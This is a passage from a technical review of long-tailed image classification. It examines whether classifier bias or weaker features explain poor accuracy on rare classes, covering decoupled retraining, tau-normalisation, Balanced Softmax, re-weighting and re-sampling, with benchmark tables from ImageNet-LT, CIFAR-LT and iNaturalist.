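At $\tau=0$ nothing changes, and at $\tau=1$ all the vectors have the same length. Kang and colleagues choose a value in between on held-out data. (This $\tau$ has nothing to do with the factor of the same name in logit adjustment.)

Learnable weight scaling (LWS) also keeps the directions, but it learns a separate multiplier for each class, $\tilde w_c = s_c\,w_c$, using class-balanced sampling.

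The length of a weight vector matters because a logit (leaving out the bias term) is the product of the weight vector's length, the feature vector's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Kang and colleagues found that after ordinary training, classes with more images tend to have longer weight vectors. Suppose two weight vectors are at right angles and the head class's is twice as long as the tail class's. The boundary then lies 63 degrees from the head class's vector and 27 degrees from the tail class's. With $\tau = 0.7$, the value Kang and colleagues chose for ImageNet-LT, these angles become 51 and 39 degrees, and with $\tau = 1$ both are 45 degrees.

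But the link between weight length and class size depends on the optimiser. Menon and colleagues found it on long-tailed CIFAR data when they trained with SGD with momentum. When they used Adam, the lengths were either unrelated to class frequency or smaller for more frequent classes, although the balanced error was about the same. Tau-normalisation therefore does little for a network trained with Adam, and weight lengths are a poor measure of how biased a classifier is.

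The results in *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (Liu and Liu, 2021) are another reason for caution. On CIFAR-10-LT, switching on class weights late in training raised accuracy from 71.3% to 75.4% but barely changed the variance of the weight vectors' lengths (50.3 before, 50.2 after). Liu and Liu infer that the features had improved, but better directions for the weight vectors would explain the gain equally well.

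*Distribution Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) puts several of these methods into one formula for the corrected logit, $\alpha_c\, g_c(x) + \beta_c$. Logit adjustment sets $\alpha_c = 1$ and uses only the offset $\beta_c$. Tau-normalisation and LWS set $\beta_c = 0$ and use only the multiplier $\alpha_c$. Like an offset, a positive multiplier cannot change which images score higher for a given class, so tau-normalisation and LWS have the same limit as prior correction. Retraining and nearest class mean can also change the directions of the class weight vectors. But none of the four decoupling methods can recover a distinction that the backbone has lost.

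### How much a new classifier recovers

On ImageNet-LT, with a ResNeXt-50 backbone, Kang and colleagues report these accuracies in percent:

| Classifier | What the second step fits | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | nothing | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| NCM | class averages | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
| cRT | about two million weights | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
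| Tau-normalisation | one number | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| LWS | 1,000 multipliers | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |

Retraining the classifier raises accuracy on the Few classes by 19.3 points without changing the features, so the features already held much usable information that the original classifier did not use. Tau-normalisation reaches nearly the same overall accuracy by tuning a single number. Most of the gain therefore comes from removing a simple advantage that the original classifier gave to large classes.

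Later classifiers recovered still more. Zhang and colleagues learn both $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ and let the strength of the correction vary from image to image. With the same architecture and similar training, their method reaches 61.5% on Many, 50.7% on Medium and 33.1% on Few, which is better than LWS in every group. They also refitted a classifier on the full balanced ImageNet, using features learned from ImageNet-LT, and it was much more accurate than cRT. cRT's 27.0% is therefore a lower bound on what the features allow.

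Kang and colleagues also tried updating more of the network in the second stage:

| Part updated | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone and classifier | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Backbone and classifier, learning rate cut to a tenth | 61.9 | 45.6 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Last block of the backbone and classifier | 61.4 | 45.8 | 24.5 | 48.9 |
| Classifier only | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

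Freezing the backbone gives the best result on Medium, Few and overall, so it is good practical advice for their second stage, but it doesn't generalise to all second stages. Bhat and colleagues did better by updating every layer when their second stage used Balanced Softmax. If an attempt to improve the features makes them worse, the attempt may be at fault, and the features could still have had plenty of room for improvement.

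### A comparison without a balanced baseline

The claim about representations rests on a different experiment. Kang and colleagues trained several backbones on the same long-tailed data, varying only how often training showed each class. The probability of drawing an image from class $c$ was

$$p_c = \frac{n_c^{\,q}}{\sum_k n_k^{\,q}}.$$

Setting $q=1$ gives natural sampling, in which every image is equally likely, while $q=0$ gives class-balanced sampling and $q=\tfrac12$ falls between the two. A fourth schedule moved gradually from natural to class-balanced sampling.

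When the backbone and classifier were trained together, natural sampling gave the lowest overall accuracy, 44.4%, compared with 45.1% for class-balanced sampling and 47.2% for the gradual schedule. Once the classifier was rebuilt, the backbone from natural sampling gave the highest overall accuracy. On the Few classes, cRT with that backbone reached 27.0%, whereas joint training with class-balanced sampling reached 15.5%. Both classifiers learned from class-balanced draws, so the difference probably comes mostly from the backbones.

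Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *BBN*, independently found the same thing. They trained backbones with plain cross-entropy, re-weighting and re-sampling, froze each one, and trained a new classifier on it by each of the three methods. On CIFAR-100-LT with imbalance factor 50, plain training gave the best features for every type of classifier, and re-balanced classifiers beat plain ones on every backbone. The pattern held when they fitted classifiers for the ten classes of CIFAR-10-LT on the same backbones.

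Both studies rank backbones trained on long-tailed data. Neither includes a backbone trained on balanced data, and class-balanced sampling is no substitute for balanced data. In 90 epochs on ImageNet-LT, with as many draws per epoch as there are images, class-balanced sampling shows each image of a five-image class about 2,100 times and each image of the largest class about eight times. The extra repetitions add no new images to the tail class.

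The experiments compare $A(f,c)$ for different versions of $f_{\text{long-tailed}}$. The feature-space bias $B(c)$ also depends on $A(f_{\text{balanced}},c)$, which they do not measure, so natural sampling could be the best of several recipes and still yield much worse features for tail classes than balanced data would.

*Exploring Balanced Feature Spaces for Representation Learning* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a later study by Bingyi Kang, who was also first author on the decoupling paper, did vary the training data. It compares models trained on datasets ranging from balanced to long-tailed and reports a "large performance drop" for supervised methods as imbalance grew. This fits poorly with the idea that imbalance does not matter for representations.

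In the decoupling paper, Kang and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a small network of two or three layers, and overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell from 49.4% to 48.0% at best. They take this as a sign that the backbone already separates the classes well enough for a linear classifier. But a larger classifier can also more easily overfit a class with five images, so the drop would be unsurprising even with poor features.

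In the other result, by contrast, training a larger backbone, ResNeXt-152, on the same images raises Few accuracy under tau-normalisation from 30.7% to 35.8%. The smaller network's features therefore limited accuracy on the Few classes, though a larger backbone might help just as much after balanced training.

Liu and Liu provide some evidence for the original claim. They held one CIFAR-10 class at 100 images and raised the other nine from 100 to 5,000 images each. Accuracy on the small class did not clearly fall, although the imbalance ratio rose from 1 to 50. Cutting the same class from 5,000 images to 100, with the others held at 5,000, did lower its accuracy. For this class, scarcity appears to do more harm than imbalance. However, they tested only one class and measured only the accuracy of the whole network. The extra images may have improved the shared features while also strengthening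 the classifier's bias against the small class, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

Results on Places-LT are weaker evidence about whether the features are sound than they seem, because Kang and colleagues follow the usual protocol of starting from a backbone pretrained on the full, balanced ImageNet. Decoupling raises Few accuracy from 8.2% to as much as 31.8%, but some of that gain is due to features the network learned before any training on long-tailed data.

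### Equal accuracy on iNaturalist

The best evidence that the classifier is the main problem comes from iNaturalist 2018. With a ResNet-50 trained for 200 epochs, Kang and colleagues report:

| Classifier | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 75.7 | 66.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| cRT | 73.2 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| Tau-normalisation | 71.1 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| LWS | 71.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

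Tau-normalisation brings accuracy on all three groups to within about two points of each other and raises overall accuracy by 3.5 points. Changing the lengths of the classifier's weight vectors therefore closes almost the whole gap. If the features did not separate rare species from the others, this adjustment could not raise accuracy on rare species to 69%.

The equality depends partly on the choice of $\tau$. In a shorter run of 90 epochs, $\tau=0.2$ gives 69.0% on Many and 63.6% on Few, while $\tau=0.3$ gives 65.6% and 65.9%. Raising $\tau$ by 0.1 removes a gap of 5.4 points with the features held fixed. With a ResNet-101 trained for 200 epochs, tau-normalisation puts the Few classes ahead, at 72.2% against 68.6% for Many, but this is not evidence that imbalance gives rare species better features. Because the gap between groups depends on the classifier's settings, a gap of zero doesn't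 show that the features are sound.

### Classifier bias after Balanced Softmax

Terven and colleagues asked in July 2026 whether a network trained with Balanced Softmax, which already corrects for the class prior, still has a biased classifier. Their method, BS-cRT, trains the whole network with Balanced Softmax, then freezes the backbone and continues training the existing classifier on batches that draw classes uniformly, typically eight images from each of 16 classes. The second stage keeps the same loss, including the offset for the original class frequencies. The classifier normalises the lengths of both the features and the weights, so it compares only their directions and tau-normalisation cannot improve it.

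These are the accuracies before and after the second stage, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, imbalance factor 100 | 61.85 → 57.16 | 40.42 → 40.99 | 19.91 → 25.06 | 40.73 → 41.07 |
| ImageNet-LT | 63.56 → 54.49 | 51.39 → 48.51 | 38.21 → 45.13 | 51.01 → 49.37 |
| Places-LT | 36.84 → 26.24 | 27.54 → 30.54 | 18.61 → 28.39 | 27.64 → 28.38 |

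Terven and colleagues found that retraining the classifier without changing the features raised accuracy on the Few classes in every run of all eight settings they tested. They conclude that part of the error left by Balanced Softmax is in the classifier. An extension that added synthetic points near the boundaries did worse than plain retraining.

Some of the gain may be over-correction, though. Uniform class draws already remove the prior, so on these batches the ideal probability of class $y$ is proportional to $P(x|y)$. Balanced Softmax fits $g_y(x)+\log\pi_y$ to the logarithm of that probability, which makes the ideal logit

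$$g_y(x) = \log P(x|y) - \log \pi_y + \text{(a term that all classes share)}.$$

At test time the method uses $g_y(x)$ without adjustment. At an imbalance factor of 100, this would wrongly favour the smallest class over the largest by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Ren and colleagues warned about this combination and calculated that near convergence it weights a class by roughly $1/n_c^2$, whereas a weight of $1/n_c$ would balance the classes. A short second stage that starts from the old classifier may not reach that weighting, but it tends toward it.

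The results on the larger datasets look like over-correction. On ImageNet-LT, overall accuracy falls by 1.6 points, and on Places-LT the Few classes end up ahead of the Many classes. The CIFAR results are better evidence of leftover classifier bias, because overall accuracy rises by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100-LT and 2.2 on CIFAR-10-LT at imbalance factor 100. Shifting a well-placed boundary to favour rare classes would normally lower overall accuracy. Terven and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other losses in the second stage. Such tests would help to distinguish over-correction from leftover bias.

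### Three parts of the leftover gap

After BS-cRT, Many accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT is 57.16% and Few accuracy is 25.06%. The remaining gap of 32 points has three possible sources, which the definition of feature-space bias helps to separate. Two rounds of classifier correction are therefore not enough reason to attribute the whole gap to the features.

For a group of classes $G$, let $A(f,G)$ be the average result of the oracle classifier test and $B(G)$ the average feature-space bias. Let $E(G)$ be the accuracy lost because the actual classifier is worse than the oracle classifier on the same features. The accuracy that a paper reports for the group is then

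$$\text{acc}(G) = A(f_{\text{balanced}},G) - B(G) - E(G),$$

and the gap between Many and Few is

$$\underbrace{A(f_{\text{balanced}},\text{Many}) - A(f_{\text{balanced}},\text{Few})}_{\text{different classes}} + \underbrace{B(\text{Few}) - B(\text{Many})}_{\text{weaker features}} + \underbrace{E(\text{Few}) - E(\text{Many})}_{\text{worse classifier}}.$$

Decoupling changes only the part of the gap that comes from the classifier. A large improvement from decoupling means that this part was large, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from weaker features. A gap of 32 points could consist of 5 points from differences between the classes themselves, 25 from weaker features and 2 from a worse classifier, or of 5 from the classes, 2 from the features and 25 from the classifier. The published accuracies would be the same in both cases.

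The classifier part can be large even when the features are excellent and the prior has no influence. Suppose that two classes have features with 50 dimensions, a variance of 1 in each dimension, and means 4 apart. With exact means, a nearest-mean classifier gets 97.7% on both. Now let the mean of the common class be exact, but estimate the mean of the rare class from $n$ images. The error in that estimate has an expected squared length of $50/n$, and accuracy on the rare class is approximately

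$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{16-50/n}{2\sqrt{16+50/n}}\right).$$

This gives an accuracy on the rare class of 97% with 100 images, 94% with 20, and only 72% with five. Accuracy on the common class rises above 99%, because the misplaced mean tends to lie farther away. With five images, the two classes therefore differ by about 27 points, even though their features are equally good.

Class-balanced sampling doesn't help with this, because repeating five images gives the same average. In a real classifier, the backbone has also been fitted to those five images, so their features may be tidier than those of new images. The ImageNet-LT results are consistent with a shortage of data at the classifier stage. Tau-normalisation and LWS keep the old weight directions and fit few parameters, yet both beat cRT, which fits far more, by over three points on the Few classes.

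Weak features and a bad classifier can also reinforce each other, because a given prior shifts the boundary farther when the class means are closer together. Liu and Liu improved the features by first training the network to recognise how far an image had been rotated, which needs no class labels. On CIFAR-100-LT with imbalance factor 100, this raised accuracy from 40.8% to 44.1% for a method that already re-weighted the classes late in training. Features were therefore still limiting accuracy after re-balancing. The experiment does not show that imbalance had damaged them, since the same pretraining might also help a network trained on balanced data.

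The remaining part of the gap arises because Many and Few contain different classes. *Curvature-Balanced Feature Manifold Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ma, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that tail classes are not always the hard ones, and that networks favour some classes even when all have the same number of examples. If the Few classes of a benchmark are harder, they will score lower however the network is trained. On an artificial benchmark, researchers could largely remove this part of the gap by repeating the experiment with class sizes assigned at random.

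Differences in difficulty between classes can also hide feature-space bias. Suppose the rare species in iNaturalist are, on average, easier to identify than the common ones. Balanced training would then give the rare species higher accuracy, and equal accuracy after tau-normalisation would mean that they had lost this advantage.

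## Why does re-weighting or re-sampling during training often fail to repair the features?

Re-sampling and re-weighting could improve the features because, unlike the second stage of decoupling, they affect how the backbone is trained, but they often don't. A network that can fit every training image may learn nearly the same solution however the images are weighted. When the weighting does affect the solution, it makes the network fit the same few rare images more closely, which can make the features worse.

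### One objective, two methods

Re-sampling draws class $j$ with probability $p_j = n_j^{\,q}/\sum_i n_i^{\,q}$, the rule from the decoupling experiments, and then picks one of its images at random. If $L_j$ is the average loss over the images of class $j$, the expected loss of a draw is $\sum_j p_j L_j$. Re-weighting keeps ordinary sampling and multiplies the loss $\ell_i$ of each image by a weight for its class:

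$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{y_i}\,\ell_i = \sum_j \frac{n_j w_j}{n}\,L_j.$$

The two objectives are identical when $w_j = n\,p_j/n_j$, which is proportional to $n_j^{\,q-1}$. Class-balanced sampling ($q=0$) is therefore equivalent to weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency, and sampling with $q=\tfrac12$ is equivalent to weighting by the inverse square root of its frequency.

Inverse-frequency weighting and class-balanced sampling give the same expected update, but weighting makes the updates noisier because rare classes contribute to them infrequently and in large amounts. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, calculates that on CIFAR-100-LT with imbalance factor 100, an ordinary batch of 128 images contains on average 5.9 images of the largest class and 0.059 of the smallest. The smallest class is missing from about 94% of batches.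 Weighting leaves it missing from those batches and multiplies its loss by 21.7 when it appears. Class-balanced sampling puts an average of 1.28 images of every class into each batch, at normal weight.

Neither method changes $L_j$ itself. For a class with five images, it remains an average over those five.

### How a flexible network undoes the weights

When a model is too small to classify every training image correctly, the loss weights influence which images it gets wrong. A deep network can usually fit all of its training images, so the weights don't have this effect.

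Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that gradient descent on cross-entropy turns a linear classifier's boundary towards the maximum-margin solution when the data are separable, meaning that some flat boundary divides them without error. The maximum-margin solution is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest images on either side. On separable data, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, because scaling up the classifier's weights always lowers the loss. As the scale grows, the images closest to the boundary dominate the loss. The maximum-margin solution depends only on where the images lie, so counting an image a hundred times doesn't move it.

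A short calculation shows how the weights fade. Let $m$ be an image's margin, here the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the other. For large $m$ the cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a class weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

The weight has the same effect as subtracting $\ln w$ from the margin. Suppose one rare and one common image lie closest to the boundary, and the rare one has weight $w$. They pull on the boundary equally hard when

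$$w\,e^{-m_{\text{rare}}} = e^{-m_{\text{common}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{\text{rare}} - m_{\text{common}} = \ln w.$$

A weight of 100 makes the two margins differ by 4.6. If they average 10, the margin is 12.3 for the rare image and 7.7 for the common one, and the boundary lies 61.5% of the way from the rare image to the common one. If they average 100, the margins are 102.3 and 97.7, and the boundary is at 51.2%, close to the 50% it would be without weights.

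Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for weighted losses. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the distance between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n + D_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin, $M$ limits the size of the class weights, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far those weights are from $p^*$, the weights that the maximum-margin solution puts on the images nearest the boundary. The class weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training converges but not which solution it converges to.

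Convergence is extremely slow because of the $\log t$ in the denominator. In the linear model with a fixed step size, the margin grows roughly like $\ln t$, so going from a margin of 10 to 100 would take about $10^{39}$ times as many steps. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) also object that the bias towards the maximum margin appears only very late. The theorem gives only the limit, so experiments are needed to show whether real networks get close to it.

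### A test with cats and dogs

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each. They used 17 pairs of class weights, ranging from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs from nine random starting points per pair. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end there was no clear relationship, and test accuracy was between 80% and 85% for every weighting.

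The differently weighted networks also labeled individual images similarly. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random initialization. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine networks, which removes much of the random variation. Even so, a weight ratio of 256 evidently had little effect on the labels.

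The main experiment had balanced classes. In another, Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class and reduced the other's weight by the same factor, as a practitioner would to correct the imbalance. The weighting failed to balance the predictions. Removing images did change them, which fits the theory because it changes where the data lie, while re-weighting doesn't. The effect of weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases, but only after more than 100 epochs, and practitioners usually stop after three or four.

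Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights can lose their influence on the whole network. This makes a lasting benefit to the features unlikely in that setting, but they measured only predictions and did not examine the features directly.

### When the weights keep their effect

The argument needs separable data, long training and freely growing logits, so the weights can survive if any of these is missing.

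**Early stopping.** Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed a simplified network in which half of the classes have $R$ times as many examples as the other half. Without weights, the last distinction between classes takes $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn as the first. With weights proportional to the inverse square root of class size, the ratio never exceeds $\sqrt2$. At $R=100$, the ratio is 10 without weights and 1.29 with them. Both versions end with the same logits, so weighting helps only if training stops before the two versions converge. The analysis uses squared loss and covers how fast the network fits its training data, leaving a theory of test accuracy to future work. In a small experiment with four classes of handwritten digits, weighting raised test accuracy on the rare classes much earlier.

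L2 regularisation penalises large model weights, which keeps the logits from growing without limit, so $\ln w$ stays significant. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of re-weighting, while dropout, which doesn't penalise large weights, did not. The strength of the class correction therefore depends on a setting that people choose for other reasons. L2 regularisation may also be unreliable for this purpose. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats the cat-and-dog experiment and again reports that the effect of re-weighting fades, but L2 regularisation did not restore it when the classes were imbalanced.

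Batch normalisation is a standard component that rescales the signals inside a network. Byrd and Lipton found that class weights still affected residual networks with batch normalisation after 1,000 epochs, but the effect disappeared when they removed batch normalisation. They could not explain why.

Xu and colleagues prove that loss weights have a permanent effect on a linear classifier when it can't separate the training data, because the loss on the inseparable part has a finite minimum whose position depends on the weights. Noisy labels alone don't guarantee a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the network fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites a finding that larger models respond less to loss weights than smaller ones.

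Most long-tailed benchmarks use batch normalisation, an L2 penalty and at most a few hundred epochs, so weights often matter there. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a class-weighted loss on ImageNet-LT raised accuracy on the Few classes from 8.6% to 15.6% in 90-epoch runs and from 12.6% to 34.0% in 200-epoch runs. Accuracy on the Many classes barely changed in the shorter runs and fell by 9 points in the longer ones. The weights had more effect with longer training, the opposite of what Byrd and Lipton saw, so the fading effect of weights can't be the only reason re-balancing so often disappoints.

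### What repetition teaches

Class-balanced sampling shows the network far fewer of the varied head-class images, from which it could learn generally useful features, and repeats the same few tail-class images far more often.

Repeating a tail class's few images adds no information about how the class varies, but it strengthens the pressure to classify those images correctly. The model can do this using anything the images share, such as a background or a pose. Such a shortcut lowers the training loss as much as a real feature of the class would, but it fails on new images.

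Yuan compared samplers on CIFAR-100-LT using the same images and starting weights for each. At imbalance factor 100, class-balanced sampling lowered accuracy in every group, including the tail classes. At imbalance factor 50, only the head and medium classes lost accuracy. Yuan attributes these losses to overfitting on the repeated images.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, found a similar pattern with inverse-frequency weights:

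| Imbalance factor (CIFAR-100-LT) | No weights | Inverse-frequency weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| 100 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| 200 | 36.8 | 25.3 |

If the network had undone the weights, the two columns would be about equal. The drop of 11.5 points means that the weights had an effect, and that it was harmful.

These figures reflect both the features and the classifier, but the survey also evaluates the features separately. After 90 epochs on ImageNet-LT, a backbone trained with class-balanced sampling reached 44.9% with a retrained classifier, five points below one trained with ordinary sampling. After 200 epochs the gap was 7.3 points, and accuracy on the Few classes was 13.5% with class-balanced sampling and 26.0% with ordinary sampling. These results agree with the comparison by Kang and colleagues and also show that longer training makes the damage worse, as one would expect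 if memorisation is the cause.

### When re-sampling does improve the features

If memorised backgrounds are the problem, re-sampling should work on images that have none. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, tested this with long-tailed versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), which show objects on plain backgrounds. The accuracies below are for training the whole network with ordinary or class-balanced sampling:

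| Dataset | All, ordinary | All, balanced | Few, ordinary | Few, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-LT | 65.8 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| Fashion-LT | 45.6 | 80.5 | 0.0 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 39.1 | 34.1 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet-LT | 35.0 | 37.6 | 4.7 | 16.7 |

On the first two datasets, balanced sampling throughout training also beat cRT by a wide margin. Both methods train the classifier on balanced samples, so the advantage must come largely from better features. On CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT, cRT did best.

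The two successes come from an unusual setup, however, so plain backgrounds are only one possible explanation for them. Shi and colleagues reduced the features to two dimensions to plot them, and trained for only eight epochs. Two dimensions leave little room for ten classes, and eight epochs may be early enough for the benefit that Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe.

A more direct test of the role of backgrounds used colored digits. Images of the five head classes got random colors, while each of the five tail classes got a single color, which the network could memorize instead of the digit's shape. Balanced sampling now did worse than ordinary sampling on both head and tail classes. But the coloring procedure also flips labels with a probability of one quarter, and repeating a mislabeled tail image would do harm even without color. Stronger evidence for the role of backgrounds comes from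 CIFAR-100-LT, where pasting backgrounds from head-class images onto the repeated tail images brought accuracy to 45.8%, compared with 42.3% for cRT.

The timing of re-balancing also matters. In the same comparison on CIFAR-100-LT, re-sampling only near the end of training raised accuracy from 38.3% to 41.6%, and re-weighting only near the end gave 41.5%. Yuan's best sampler for tail classes shifted gradually from ordinary to balanced sampling. It raised tail accuracy from 10.8% to 13.5% and improved it in all three runs, but overall accuracy was indistinguishable from that of ordinary sampling.

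Late re-balancing lets the backbone learn from all the data first, and training ends before the repeated images can do much damage. Its success need not conflict with the theory that weights help early, because that theory describes how soon a network fits its rare training images. Late re-balancing resembles decoupling, which reached a similar 42.3%, so the gain from a late start is weak evidence of better features.

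### Offsets and multipliers

Another group of methods changes the logits inside the loss. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine them with re-weighting in the vector-scaling loss:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\,\omega_y \log \frac{e^{\Delta_y g_y(x)+\iota_y}}{\sum_c e^{\Delta_c g_c(x)+\iota_c}}.$$

The weight $\omega_y$ multiplies the loss, the offset $\iota_y$ is added to the logit, and the factor $\Delta_y$ multiplies the logit. Balanced Softmax uses only the offset, with $\iota_y = \log\pi_y$. LDAM, the label-distribution-aware margin loss that Cao and colleagues introduced in 2019, is also additive. It subtracts $\tfrac12(n_{\min}/n_y)^{1/4}$ from the logit of an image's own class, so that logit must exceed the others by a larger margin when the class is rare. At imbalance factor 100, the extra margin is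 0.5 for the smallest class and 0.16 for the largest.

Late in training, an offset behaves like a weight. With two classes and a large margin $m$, where $\iota_y$ now stands for the offset that raises the loss on class $y$, the loss is approximately

$$\omega_y\,e^{\iota_y}\,e^{-\Delta_y m} = e^{-(\Delta_y m\,-\,\iota_y\,-\,\ln\omega_y)}.$$

An offset of 4.6 therefore does the same as a weight of 100, and both become negligible as $m$ grows. A multiplier grows with the margin and keeps its influence. If $\Delta$ is 0.5 for the rare class and 1 for the common one, the nearest rare image ends up with twice the margin of the nearest common image, however large the logits become. Kini and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers on separable data. Weights and offsets drop out of the limit, and the ratio of the margins tends to $\Delta_{\text{common}}/\Delta_{\text{rare}}$. (In a classifier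 that fixes the lengths of features and weights, the logits can't grow without limit, so offsets can keep their effect there.)

Early in training, the same multiplier hurts the rare class. When all logits are near zero, the size of an image's update is proportional to $\omega_y\Delta_y$, so a small $\Delta$ acts like a small weight. The vector-scaling loss adds offsets to counter this. After 200 epochs on long-tailed CIFAR-10, a network trained with multipliers alone reached about 93% training accuracy, and one trained with both multipliers and offsets reached about 97%. After 300 epochs, their balanced test accuracies were very close, as the theory predicts.

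On CIFAR-100-LT with imbalance factor 100, Kini and colleagues report accuracies of 38.8% for plain cross-entropy, 34.7% for re-sampling, 40.5% for re-weighting, 42.9% for offsets, 42.6% for multipliers and 43.5% for offsets and multipliers together. They tuned the last three losses on the test set, and the combined loss includes the other two as special cases, so its small lead is expected. The theorem assumes fixed features and describes where the boundary goes. A multiplier can leave more room around a rare class whose new images scatter widely, but that compensates for poor features without improving them.

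### Different losses, similar features

If these losses improved the features by different amounts, the differences should persist after retraining each classifier in the same way. The survey tested this on ImageNet-LT with ordinary softmax, Balanced Softmax, focal loss and equalization loss. Focal loss reduces the weight of images the network already classifies well, and equalization loss reduces how much common-class images push down the scores of rare classes.

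| Loss used to train the backbone | All, joint training | All, classifier retrained | Few, joint training | Few, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 46.8 | 50.2 | 12.6 | 25.5 |
| Focal loss | 47.2 | 50.7 | 13.1 | 26.9 |
| Equalization loss | 48.0 | 50.6 | 17.2 | 27.1 |
| Balanced Softmax | 51.2 | 50.6 | 32.1 | 26.2 |

Retraining the classifier shrinks the spread in overall accuracy across losses from 4.4 points to 0.5, and the spread in Few accuracy from 19.5 points to 1.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the losses learn features of similar quality. If so, most of Balanced Softmax's advantage lies in its classifier. However, the retrained classifiers also had as few as five images per class, so they might miss differences in the features that an oracle classifier could use. The test also did not include plain inverse-frequency weighting.

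The best recent case for re-weighting comes from Wang and colleagues. They set each class's weight from its current loss, aiming to equalize the weighted losses, and correct for how often each class appears in a batch. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT with imbalance factor 100 rises from 41.6% to 47.9%, so not all weighting schemes share the problems of inverse-frequency weights.

They also report that the network comes closer to the symmetric arrangement typical of balanced training. But one of the two measures that improved uses only the classifier's weights, and the other compares those weights with the average features of each class. The measure that uses only features, comparing the scatter within classes to the distance between them, was low for most of the methods. On ImageNet-LT, their re-weighting brings accuracy on the Few classes to only 8.3%, while the survey reports more than 25% from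 retraining the classifier on features from ordinary training.

Some of the shortfall of re-weighting and margin methods may also come from incomplete optimisation, which changing the class weights alone does not fix. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) examines the curvature of the loss separately for each class and reports that training ends near a minimum for head classes but near a saddle point for tail classes, where the loss could still fall in some directions. Sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss, improved several of these methods.

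## How do we know whether rare classes get worse features?

A retrained classifier can still fail on a rare class because it had too few images of that class to learn from. The oracle classifier test rules out this cause by fitting the classifier on plentiful balanced data. Other tests are more direct measures of the features, but most also depend on things other than how well the features separate the classes.

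### The oracle classifier test

Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data*, and also did the balanced training that the definition of $B(c)$ requires. They trained one network on balanced data and an identical one on a long-tailed version, then froze the long-tailed backbone and refitted its classifier on the full balanced training set. The imbalance factor was 100 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 20 for CelebA, where the task was to classify black-haired celebrities as men or women. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes, in percent. The balanced figure for CIFAR-10 comes from cross-entropy in all three rows.

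| Dataset and loss | Balanced training | Long-tailed training | Long-tailed backbone, refitted classifier | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 92.65 | 72.56 | 78.60 | 14.05 |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 92.65 | 70.20 | 80.44 | 12.21 |
| CIFAR-10, LDAM | 92.65 | 77.80 | 80.30 | 12.35 |
| SVHN, cross-entropy | 94.91 | 83.29 | 85.60 | 9.31 |
| CelebA, cross-entropy | 96.90 | 87.65 | 92.70 | 4.20 |

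On CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, long-tailed training lowered accuracy by 20.1 points. The new classifier recovered 6.0 of them, which leaves 70% of the drop attributable to the features. That share is 80% on SVHN and 45% on CelebA. On these datasets, at least, the results contradict Kang and colleagues' suggestion that imbalance might not matter for representations.

The results also bear on whether different losses produce different features. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies by 7.6 points across the three losses before the refit and by 1.8 points after it. This agrees with the survey's results on ImageNet-LT, although the classifier here had 5,000 images per class with which to detect any differences in the features.

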